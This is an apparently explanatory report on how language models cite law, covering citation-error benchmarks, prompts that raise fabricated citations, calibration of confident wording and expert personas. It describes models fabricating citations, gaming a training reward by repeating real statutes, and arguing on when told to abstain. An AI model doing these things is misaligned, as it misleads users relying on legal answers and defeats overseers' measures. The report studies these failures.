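GPT-5.4 graded its own citations, so the grades could be biased. The researchers had a legal team check a sample by hand, looking up each norm. The team agreed with the grader 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The grader raised no false alarms, so the disagreements must have been bad citations it missed, and the true share of errors may be somewhat higher than reported. GPT-5.4 also graded its own answers more harshly than the humans did, and this gap was larger than its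 average gap for the other models. But that comparison covered the overall quality of the answers, so it doesn't fully settle whether the 90.3% is fair.

A trainee with the statute book could quickly answer many of the questions that the models got wrong. Of the ten hardest questions with free-text answers, four asked which article of a 2022 law on conciliation governed a particular point, and the average score on these was about 0.1 out of 1. Models did better on questions of medium complexity, which required some understanding of a norm, than on supposedly easy ones that asked for a single exact fact. An item number is such a fact, so models are likely to make mistakes when they give pinpoint citations from memory.

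Asking several models and going with the majority doesn't help much either. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so two assistants that agree on a citation may be making the same mistake.

#### Rates that depend on how much a model cites

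In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) tested weaker models and reported a lower error rate for statutes. They gave 21 essay questions from the Japanese bar examination to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, using three versions of the prompt, and collected 189 answers. A law school graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were false.

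The graduate marked a mention as false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if a quotation contradicted the original. Under that standard, a real article cited for the wrong point may not count as false, which would help explain why the rate for laws is so much lower than in Colombia.

The models also differed greatly in how often they cited the law. Given only the question, o3 mentioned laws and precedents 681 times, or about 32 times per answer, and 34.7% of the mentions were false. GPT-4o made only 103 mentions, about five per answer, and 11.7% were false. But law professors scored GPT-4o's answers lower, at an average of 16 out of 100 compared with 30 for o3's. A model can have a low error rate because it cites little law, so a test needs to measure recall as well as precision.

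Supplying the text of the relevant articles reduced the errors. The figures below, which cover laws and precedents together, compare prompts that contained only sample answers with prompts that also included the articles.

| Model | False mentions, sample answers only | False mentions, articles added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| o3 | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 10.2% |

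A legally trained researcher had selected the articles by hand, so this is close to the best that retrieval could do for these models. The supplied material consisted of statutes, so it can't have done much to reduce false precedents.

#### Measuring citations against a court's

The Thai benchmark is stricter because it compares each answer with the sections that the court relied on. By this measure, even models that invent nothing get mediocre scores. When answering from memory, the large providers' proprietary models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.60. With the search tool, the 13 proprietary models scored between 0.46 and 0.66, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the best at 0.657.

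The main reason is that these models cite too much. With search, they found most of the court's sections (recall between 0.69 and 0.88) but added many others (precision between 0.36 and 0.61).

An additional section isn't necessarily an error. A court cites what it needs to decide the dispute, and a careful adviser might also mention a neighbouring provision. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked at answers that cited more than twice as many sections as the court, including all of the court's own. Of the additional sections, 78% came from the same act as one of the court's, and the answers still scored above the average for the model that wrote them. The low precision therefore exaggerates the problem, although a reader still has to look up every section cited.

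The recall of 0.69 is harder to excuse. It means a model misses about three in ten of the sections on which the court based its decision, and the reader can't tell from the answer what is missing. A lawyer can check the citations a model gives, but has to research the question again to find the ones it left out.

When the models received the court's sections in the prompt, F1 rose to between 0.86 and 0.92. These models therefore have much more trouble finding the right provisions than citing them correctly when the prompt supplies them.

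### Citing the right number from the wrong version

A citation can give the right law and section number but still lead to the wrong rule if the section has been amended. In one of the Thai cases, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the 1999 version of the relevant section did not include siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. The same model reached the court's result using the 1999 text and the opposite result using the current text, which has the same section number.

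Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share was 67.1%.

To measure how much the wrong version of a law harms answers, one study gave 13 open-weight models the sections that the court had cited, either as they stood on the date of the decision or as they stand now. Three AI graders then marked the answers on the ten-point scale that Thai bar examiners use.

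| What happened to the law after the decision | Points lost by reading the current text |
|---|---|
| Amendment changed only the wording | 0.00 |
| Amendment changed the rule | 0.45 |
| Legislature repealed the provision | 0.79 |

When a provision had been repealed, the current law often contained no text for it, so the model had to answer without any. Having any legal text at all added between 0.8 and 2.4 points on average, which is modest in absolute terms. But in the case of the dead woman's sister, the outcome depended on the version of the law.

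The size of an amendment is a poor guide to its importance. One Thai bankruptcy provision used to protect certain buyers from "the two preceding sections". The legislature changed this to a reference to section 115 alone, so those buyers lost their protection under section 114. Someone comparing the two versions could easily mistake the change for a minor wording edit.

Where an amendment had changed the rule, reading the wrong version of the law lowered citation F1 by just 0.04, because the models still cited the right section numbers. An operator who tests an assistant only by comparing references could therefore give an excellent score to a product that applies old law.

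Web search does not reliably solve the problem. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with search on, for Article 82 of the Chinese securities law as of 31 August 2014. It returned a rule on takeover bids, which had been Article 82 in the 1998 version. By 2014 that rule had moved to Article 89, and Article 82 prohibited the use of public funds to trade securities. The web page's 1998 date appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model used the page anyway because other search results seemed to confirm the text.

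### Why the figures differ so much

Published error rates range from zero to nearly 90%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. For example, an assistant might tell the rejected applicant about the right to deletion, the exception for legal claims and the one-month deadline, and cite Articles 17(1)(a), 17(3)(b) and 12(3) GDPR. The second citation should be 17(3)(e).

- All three provisions exist, so the rate of invented citations is 0%.
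- One of the three doesn't support its claim, so the rate of wrong citations is 33%.
- The answer contains at least one error, so the share of faulty answers is 100%.

The figures are all accurate, but each would give a quite different impression if reported alone. The studies also used different models and gave them different access to the law.

| Study | Models | Access to the law | What the figure counts | Result |
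|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 10, early 2025 or before | Memory | Provisions placed in the right article | 58.8% for the best model |
| Choi and colleagues | 3, from 2024 and 2025 | Memory, or articles supplied | False mentions of laws | 14.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15, old and recent | Memory | Wrong or non-existent norms | 46.8% overall, 9.7% for the best model |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 33, up to November 2026 | Memory | Sections that do not exist | 0% to 53.0% |
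| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 33, up to November 2026 | Search tool | F1 against the court's sections | 0.657 for the best model |
| *LexAgentHallu* | 18 combinations of model and software | Mostly search tools | Runs with at least one error of any kind | 89.0% for the best combination |

The last row needs the most care because *LexAgentHallu* covers 27 kinds of error, only a few of which are wrong citations. A run also counts as faulty if the model confuses the parties, misses a deadline, contradicts itself or calls the wrong tool. The AI grader checks the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so it catches mistakes that a user would never see. When the systems answered objective questions correctly, an average of 68% of the runs still contained a legal error.

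The questions were also chosen to be unusually hard. The researchers gave each candidate question with a fixed answer to six models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. This suits a benchmark meant to reveal how systems fail, but it makes the 89% figure a very poor estimate of how often an ordinary client would receive a bad answer. The figure is useful mainly for comparing systems.

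Accuracy probably also depends on which country's law a model is citing. In the Chinese test, the four models from Chinese developers took the top four places for naming the right article, ahead of American models that were stronger in general. Xu and colleagues suspect that the statutes appeared more often in the Chinese models' training data. A model's record on German or American law may therefore not carry over to a small jurisdiction.

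Operators need to know how often a leading 2026 model would write 17(3)(b) instead of 17(3)(e), but the newer results don't show this. The Thai benchmark compares section numbers and ignores paragraphs. The Colombian study sorts norms into correct, wrong and non-existent, without separately counting references that have the right article but the wrong item. The Chinese figures do go below the article, but they come from models that current ones have long surpassed. Accuracy at the paragraph level has probably improved along with the models' other abilities, especially when the model is given the text, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

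A system prompt that demands an item number for every claim therefore relies on the part of the citation with the least evidence behind it. An operator comparing products should ask whether an advertised accuracy rate covers the full reference or only the article. An answer that cites 17(3)(b) can score 67% on the full reference and 100% on the article alone.

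## What happens when a prompt demands citations

A request for exact citations can make a model more likely to fabricate them, although operators presumably include it so that the model will take more care over its sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to the same models with and without such a request. Among models that had completed the usual assistant training, the request raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%.

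### Nine hundred questions and four prompts

Naboulsi pre-registered the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. There are 300 questions each on US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third of the questions concern well-known works, such as Supreme Court decisions with at least 100 citing references. Another third concern real but obscure works, such as district court decisions with 2 to 49 citing references. The rest concern works that do not exist, so any citation a model gives in reply is fabricated.

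Naboulsi's twelve models are three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each saved at four stages of training. The three are OLMo 2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, both post-trained with a recipe called Tülu 3. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then by training that favours answers people or software rate higher.

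Each model received every question four times, without a system prompt. Only the text after the question changed.

| Prompt | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Citations expected | "Please answer with at least two academic citations supporting your claim", in a standard format |
| Abstention permitted | If unsure that a source exists, "say so plainly rather than guessing" |
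| Length matched | A request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources |

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in five databases, and an AI grader with web search examined any the software couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. An answer without citations counted as clean, even if it misstated the law.

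### What the request changed

| Models | Neutral | Citations expected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The fall in the base models probably happened because they mostly stopped giving citations when the prompt asked for them, not because they became more cautious. Base models rarely cite anything. OLMo 2 included a citation in 5.3% of its answers before post-training and in 76.3% afterwards. Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which went from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. The increase in post-trained models hardly changed with the larger group, so it is the more reliable result.

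The exact size of the increase is less certain. Naboulsi hand-checked 20 citations that the databases had confirmed and found that 8 were fabricated. The AI grader then re-examined 6,852 such citations, and the figures above include its corrections. Without those corrections, the rate in post-trained models still rises from 32% to 57%.

A request for citations is also a request for a longer answer, which has more room for false references. Length may therefore explain some of the increase in fabricated citations, but not most of it. The length-matched prompt, which tests this, produced fabricated citations in about 45% of the post-trained models' answers, 28 points below the prompt that asked for citations (13 points without the corrections).

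The number of citations explains more. Across all models, answers contained an average of 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.87 when it didn't, and one bad citation is enough to spoil an answer. In the larger group of fifteen models, Naboulsi measured how much more the request raised the odds of fabrication in post-trained models than in base models. The ratio was 6.75, but only 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations. The request is still responsible for the difference this adjustment removes, because it led to the additional citations.

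The increase was also largest where the models knew most. The figures below pool base and post-trained models.

| What the question concerns | Neutral | Citations expected | Abstention permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% |
| Non-existent work | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% |

A likely reason is that the prompt sets a quota. A model that can correctly cite the Supreme Court decision in question still has to find another citation, because the prompt requires at least two. A system prompt that requires a provision for every legal statement also sets a quota, which rises with the length of the answer.

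### The figures for case law

| Field | Neutral | Citations expected | Abstention permitted | Length matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 38.7% | 48.4% | 11.3% | 45.3% |
| Medical | 43.5% | 54.5% | 14.5% | 43.9% |
| Legal | 17.9% | 53.7% | 7.7% | 22.2% |

Law had the lowest fabrication rate under the other three prompts, but asking for citations tripled it. These figures pool all twelve models, and a quarter of the answers came from base models. If the base models fabricated almost nothing when asked for legal citations, as they did across all fields, the rate for post-trained models would be about 70%.

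Part of the jump occurred because legal answers contained more citations, averaging 1.94 under this prompt, compared with 1.23 in academic answers and 1.28 in medical ones. The wording may also have contributed, because "academic citations" is an odd request for a question about a court decision. An operator of a legal product would ask for cases or statutes.

The true legal rates could be higher than the table shows. The checks were inconclusive for 9.4% of the legal citations they covered, compared with about 0.1% in the other fields, and Naboulsi didn't count inconclusive citations as fabricated. The AI grader also had no access to CourtListener, the database of American court decisions that the software had used. It often judged a legal citation after a single search, which can confirm that a case of that name exists without confirming the volume and page, so a real case name with an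 invented reference could pass.

### Permission to abstain

By contrast, a single sentence permitting uncertainty lowered the rate from 55% to 14% for works that don't exist. The rate fell less for well-known works, where it was already low.

Much of the drop in fabricated citations with permission to abstain came from citing less. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32%. The remaining citations also seem to have been more reliable. Dividing the share of answers with a fabricated citation by the share with any citation gives a rough fabrication rate among answers that cited something. That rate was about half under the neutral prompt, a third with permission to abstain, and nearly four fifths when the prompt asked for citations.

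The permission probably also removed some correct citations that a lawyer would have wanted, and it helped some models far more than others. Naboulsi tested the two instructions only separately, so the results don't show which would have the stronger effect if both were in the same prompt. A sensible operator would combine them, as in "cite your sources, but say so if you aren't sure".

### How far the result carries

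The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Naboulsi planned to test closed models too but did not. In an earlier pilot with one closed model, Anthropic's Haiku, asking for a longer answer raised fabrication at least as much as asking for citations did, the opposite of the main result. The leading models in the Thai benchmark invented almost no statutory sections, although their task required them to cite some. The 74% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a product built on a current frontier model. It is more relevant to an operator who chooses a small open model to save money or to keep client files on the firm's own computers.

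One person, Naboulsi, supplied all the human labels. In a check of 150 citations, the grading process caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Partway through the study, the AI grader began labeling citations as fabricated more readily, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Such errors affect the absolute rates more than the differences between prompts, because the same process graded all four.

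The experiment also covered judgments but not statutes, where the same pressure would probably produce a different kind of error. An invented court decision doesn't exist, but a model guessing which point of Article 17(3) GDPR to cite would choose from five that all do. A random guess would be wrong four times in five, and each wrong guess would be a granularity error.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation, which covers both how models learn from text and how developers grade them.

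A model that learns from text will make some errors even if the text contains none. To generate only true statements, it would have to tell true statements from plausible false ones, and no model does that perfectly. Telling them apart is especially hard for isolated facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday or, in many cases, the letter that labels a point in a statute.

Later training should remove these errors, but the usual way of grading rewards guessing. Most tests measure accuracy, so a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A student taking an exam marked this way should never leave a blank, because even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers who select models by accuracy will therefore tend to select models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,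 the group's 2026 article in *Nature*, repeats this argument.

The argument identifies an incentive, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from it, or that fabrication is unavoidable. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

### When a citation is worth giving

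If wrong answers cost something, guessing stops being free. Suppose a right citation scores 1, a wrong one scores −k, and abstention scores 0. A model whose citation has a probability p of being right can expect this score for giving it:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Giving the citation is better than abstaining when this is above 0. Rearranging p − k + kp > 0 gives p(1 + k) > k, so the condition is:

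p > k ÷ (1 + k)

| Cost of a wrong citation (k) | Cite only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |

The first row is the ordinary accuracy test. The right value of k depends on the user. A wrong reference wastes a minute for a lawyer who looks up every one, but it could lose the argument for a person who sends an unchecked letter to a former employer.

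Requiring an item number for every claim removes the option of scoring 0. Suppose an answer makes five legal claims and k is 5. The probabilities are invented.

| Claim | Chance that the item number is right | Expected score for giving it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.7 |
| B | 95% | 0.7 |
| C | 90% | 0.4 |
| D | 60% | −1.4 |
| E | 40% | −2.6 |

A model that is free to abstain gives item numbers only for A, B and C. On average, it gets 2.8 citations right and 0.2 wrong, for a total score of 1.8. A model that must give all five gets 3.8 right and 1.2 wrong on average, for a score of −2.2. The rule therefore adds an average of one correct citation and one wrong one. An operator who counts only correct citations will conclude that the rule works, even though it produces six times as many errors.

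The model could also follow the rule by leaving out claims D and E. That is fine for a side remark, but it leaves the user's question unanswered if E is the deadline they asked about.

The threshold is only useful if something in the model tracks the chance of being right. Naboulsi found some evidence for this in the smallest Tülu model. A simple classifier was trained to detect fabricated citations from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. Another classifier, trained on general true and false statements, did no better than chance on citations. So the model's activity contained information that could support abstention, at least for citations, but the experiment doesn't show that the model could use this information when writing.

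### A reward for citing statutes

The same incentive appears in a method for training legal AI. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models partly with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the scores, used for Chinese law, is the share of statute citations in the model's reasoning that match a real provision in name, number and quoted text.

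| Citations in the reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Three, all false | 0 |
| Three, one of them real | 0.33 |
| Three, all real | 1 |

This reward gives an answer with no citations the same score as one whose citations are all false, so a model with no reliable citation loses nothing by guessing, as in an accuracy test. A separate reward for citation format also gives 0 when citations are missing.

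There is a reasonable case for this design. The training questions come from court cases, which always have some applicable law, so an answer that cites none is deficient. The authenticity reward is one of several, and the main ones measure the quality of the final answer. Once a model has a citation it is sure of, it has no incentive to guess at others, because adding a doubtful one can only lower the expected share of its citations that are authentic.

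The model can still raise the share of real citations by repeating a high-confidence one. One real and one false citation give a reward of 0.5. If the model cites the real provision nine times, the reward rises to 0.9, although the false citation remains.

Hu and colleagues tested for this by leaving the authenticity reward on throughout training. The average reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, and citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46. The models mentioned each correct and relevant statute 4.87 times on average, up from 1.21. But the score for applying the right statutes to the case barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The averages suggest that false citations per answer also fell a little, so the reward had some benefit, but repetition could account for most of the apparent improvement.

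The researchers switch off each additional reward when it stops improving results on a separate set of cases, then return to the best saved version of the model. With this method, answers contained 4.27 citations on average and the statute score reached 0.681. The method limits the padding, but while the reward is on, a missing citation and a false one still score the same. Scoring a false citation below a missing one, as k does in the formula above, would fix this more directly.

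*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a grader that compares an answer only with the legal text the model received, and decides whether the text fully supports, partly supports, fails to support or contradicts it. Text that merely covers the same topic doesn't count as support, and an answer whose main conclusion is invented counts as unsupported even if the claims around it are sound. Under this rubric, a model gains nothing by repeating a provision that doesn't support its conclusion.

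### Reward hacking or obedience?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. The repeated statutes in the Chinese experiment are a clear example because the researchers controlled the reward and could watch the behaviour change. Naboulsi asked whether fabricated citations in ordinary models have the same origin. If the people or software rating answers during training prefer those that look well sourced but don't check the sources, they reward fabricated citations.

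Naboulsi showed that such a preference is plausible. A simple program scored citations only on surface features, such as their number and format, without checking whether they existed. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that share fell to 52%, almost no preference. A rater who merely counts sources would therefore reward the model that fabricates more. But nobody has shown that these models were actually trained with such a rater.

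Other results fit the reward-hacking explanation less well. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, where a source plausibly exists but a model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication rose steeply for every type of question, but not especially for obscure works, and with fifteen models it rose slightly less for them.

The timing also fits poorly with a theory based on rewards. In OLMo 2, the share of answers with a fabricated citation was 3% before post-training, 34% after supervised fine-tuning and 49% after preference training, the next stage. The two Tülu models showed a similar pattern. About two thirds of OLMo 2's rise came while it was imitating example answers, before it had received any reward for its own. The examples may have taught it that good answers have references, and preference training could account for the rest of the rise.

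The rival, much simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model told to supply two citations supplies two, inventing them if it can't produce real ones. Base models haven't learned to follow instructions, which would explain why most of them didn't respond to the request. The length-matched prompt can't rule this out because it tests only for length.

Obedience seems the better explanation for the jump from 34% to 74%, partly because the same models also responded strongly to the sentence that permitted uncertainty. It explains the 34% less easily because the neutral prompt didn't ask for citations, although questions about particular works do invite references. Training incentives may well explain the 34%. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

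Few operators can change how a model was trained, but they can rewrite their own instructions. If obedience accounts for most of the jump, the operator's instruction is causing much of the harm.

### Models told to stop

Rewriting the instruction may not be enough, because models don't always abstain when told to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. This is only an anecdote, but a legal experiment suggests the same.

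In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) had models write three-step legal arguments in which one side argues from a precedent, the other responds, and the first replies. The models were supposed to stop if the cases provided no factual basis for an argument, but most argued anyway, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Zhang and colleagues concluded that models most need to improve at obeying instructions about what not to do and at abstaining when appropriate. In Demir's own test, general-purpose models chose a court holding in 38% to 86% of cases where none of the options was right.

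This seems to conflict with Naboulsi's result, where one sentence cut fabrication to between 8% and 14%, but abstaining required less in Naboulsi's task. Those models could leave out a citation and still write an answer, and Naboulsi didn't grade the rest of the answer. The models in the argument experiment had to give up the whole task, after a prompt that had just explained how to do it.

A legal assistant will face both situations. If it can't confirm that the exception for legal claims is in point (e), it can cite Article 17(3) and carry on. A sentence in the prompt may be enough to make it do so. If the rejected applicant asks for the strongest argument that the company must pay compensation, and nothing in the file supports one, the assistant has to decline the request. An operator shouldn't assume that the same sentence will make it decline.

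## What an authoritative tone does to stated confidence

An instruction to sound authoritative seems less dangerous than a demand for citations, because a model can follow it without inventing anything. Its most obvious drawback is that doubtful answers sound the same as reliable ones. It may also change what the model claims, which would be more serious, but the evidence on this is indirect because researchers have mostly tested related instructions such as "be brief" and "you are an expert".

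### Wording, internal confidence and accuracy

Suppose an assistant tells a rejected applicant, "The company can keep your file." The sentence's tone, the model's confidence in it, and the accuracy of such answers are separate matters. A model trained mostly on texts from before 2018 might assign a high probability to the old data protection Directive and cite it without qualification. Its wording would match its internal confidence, but the citation would be out of date.

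Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured wording, accuracy and internal confidence in 16 models. They had another model rate how decisive each statement sounded, from 0 to 1, after checking that such ratings tracked human ones. They compared the answers with known solutions to measure accuracy. They estimated internal confidence by collecting 20 more answers to each question and counting how often these agreed with the original. Researchers can also estimate it from the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens.

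An assistant is well calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for a different property, agreement between the model's wording and its internal confidence. An instruction about tone can worsen both kinds of calibration without making any answer less accurate.

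### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

An ECE of 0 means that stated confidence matches accuracy in every group.

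Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers. Sixty have a 95% chance of being right, perhaps because the model had the text of the statute, and the other 40 have a 55% chance. On average, 57 of the 60 and 22 of the 40 will be right, for an overall accuracy of 79%. Legal assistants rarely state percentages, so suppose readers take a flat statement to mean 95%, mild caution to mean 79% and a strong hedge to mean 55%.

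| Wording | Confidence conveyed for the 60 | Confidence conveyed for the 40 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat throughout | 95% | 95% | 16 points |
| Strong hedge throughout | 55% | 55% | 24 points |
| Mild caution throughout | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| Flat for the 60, strong hedge for the 40 | 95% | 55% | 0 |

An assistant that states every answer flatly conveys 95% confidence but is right 79% of the time, a gap of 16 points. Mild caution in every answer removes that gap but is almost as unhelpful, because the reader still can't tell which answers are weak. Of the 21 wrong answers, 18 are among the 40 doubtful ones. A lawyer with time to check 40 answers would find all 18 if the wording marked the doubtful ones, but only about eight wrong answers by choosing at random.

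An operator who measures only calibration error could approve an assistant that attaches the same vague caution to every answer. The wording also has to distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't, and using the same tone throughout can't do that, however accurate the model is overall.

### How models sound without a tone instruction

Operators who ask for an authoritative tone are often asking for something models already do. Liu and colleagues found that, without instructions about uncertainty in the prompt, models' average decisiveness was close to 1 even on answers where their internal confidence was very low.

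The main score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence. A model that states everything flatly earns 0.9 on an answer it is 90% sure of and 0.1 on one it is 10% sure of, so it averages 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, so most of them did no better than a model that states everything flatly. Asking them to express uncertainty helped somewhat. With the best prompt for each set of questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.41 to 0.61 and GPT-4o mini from 0.45 to 0.52.

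Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on legal questions and on very hard expert questions. It answered 76% of the legal questions correctly and 6% of the hard ones, but the decisiveness of its working was almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.68. Its tone would have given a reader no hint of the drop in accuracy. Prompts that had improved the wording of ordinary models made almost no difference to reasoning models.

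These models are older or smaller than the current leaders, so the exact scores may not apply to newer systems. But the results suggest that how much readers lose when a system prompt forbids hedging depends on how informative the model's hedges are. That loss grows as models get better at hedging in the right places.

### Does the instruction change the content too?

An instruction to lead with a firm conclusion could plausibly affect the reasons a model gives as well as its style, because the model's own words become part of its input. Once it has opened with "The company does not have to delete your file", a continuation that supports this conclusion becomes more probable than one that takes it back. This is only an argument, but experiments have examined the question in several ways.

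#### Instructions to be brief

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests, among other things, how well models resist misinformation. It includes 876 questions based on satirical material, in English, French and Spanish. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the elections. A model fails if it presents the satirical story as fact, for example by naming Italy and describing a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders.

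The researchers gave 17 models these questions with either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for a short answer. The short-answer prompt lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, and the effect was statistically significant in 11 models. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests this is because rebutting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. If the rejected applicant asks how to enforce the "two-week deadline" for a reply, a one-line answer leaves little room to explain that the deadline is a month.

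Models also corrected a false claim less often when the user introduced it with words such as "I firmly believe that" than when the user sounded unsure. Accuracy fell by up to 15%, and the difference was significant in 10 of the 17 models. Brevity significantly affected all three Claude models in the test, but the user's confidence affected none of them. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern.

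Neither experiment tested an instruction to sound authoritative; one varied the length of the answer and the other varied the user's tone. One of the neutral prompts and one of the brief prompts began "You are an expert at answering questions", so comparing the two kinds of prompt can't show the effect of the word "expert". The brevity result is still relevant to operators because the line "State your conclusions directly" may produce shorter answers. An operator who wants directness should still allow answers long enough for the model to correct the question.

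The benchmark's second version, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, December 2025), reported that the newest flagship models, such as GPT-5, were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at debunking false claims that users stated openly, but just as likely as other models to accept a false premise hidden in a leading question. Berenstein gave no new results for instructions to be brief, so the 20% figure comes only from models released by early 2025. The lack of progress may not extend to statutes, since the best models of late 2026 invented almost no sections of Thai law.

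#### Expert personas

Many operators use the system prompt to assign the model an expert persona, such as "You are a senior data protection lawyer", in the hope of better answers. Tests of factual knowledge provide little evidence that this helps.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas made models worse at recalling facts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. After the researchers gave it a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one.

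Personas did improve writing, formatting and the extraction of information from a text. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions and recall less of what it learned from its original training text, which would help explain why long personas hurt recall more than short ones. The models were fairly small and none of the twelve personas was a lawyer, so the 3.6-point drop doesn't predict how a legal product would perform. The drop still undercuts the assumption that calling a model an expert gives it an expert's knowledge.

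Other studies found smaller effects. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles and found little overall difference in quality but substantial changes in the kind of answer. Personas did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology, where a structured expert answer has some value. That could well apply to legal advice, although the questions were artificial and AI graded the answers.

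*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which personas had small and unpredictable effects on accuracy, including a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy". Ji and colleagues tested open-ended tasks, which are closer to what a legal assistant does. They took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, removed the role from a copy of each, and gave both versions to eight models.

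| What the researchers measured | Effect of adding the role |
|---|---|
| Depth of expert content | Up by 8 to 20 points in six models, almost unchanged in two |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | Between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better |
| Obeying every explicit constraint | Down by 17 to 30 points in all eight models |

Giving the model a role could add a lot of depth to its answers. It gave a generic answer to a request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain injuries. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model added methods suited to rare events and warned that the standard treatment could harm these patients.

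The unsupported specifics were details such as statistics, institutions and studies that the model asserted without basis in the conversation. Ji and colleagues didn't check whether these were false. About a third of the 321 failures they examined from the largest Qwen model with a role were statistics. The increase in unsupported detail disappeared after they adjusted for answer length, which suggests that adding a role leads to longer answers, and longer answers contain more such detail. An operator who adds the role still gets more unsupported detail, because the answers are longer.

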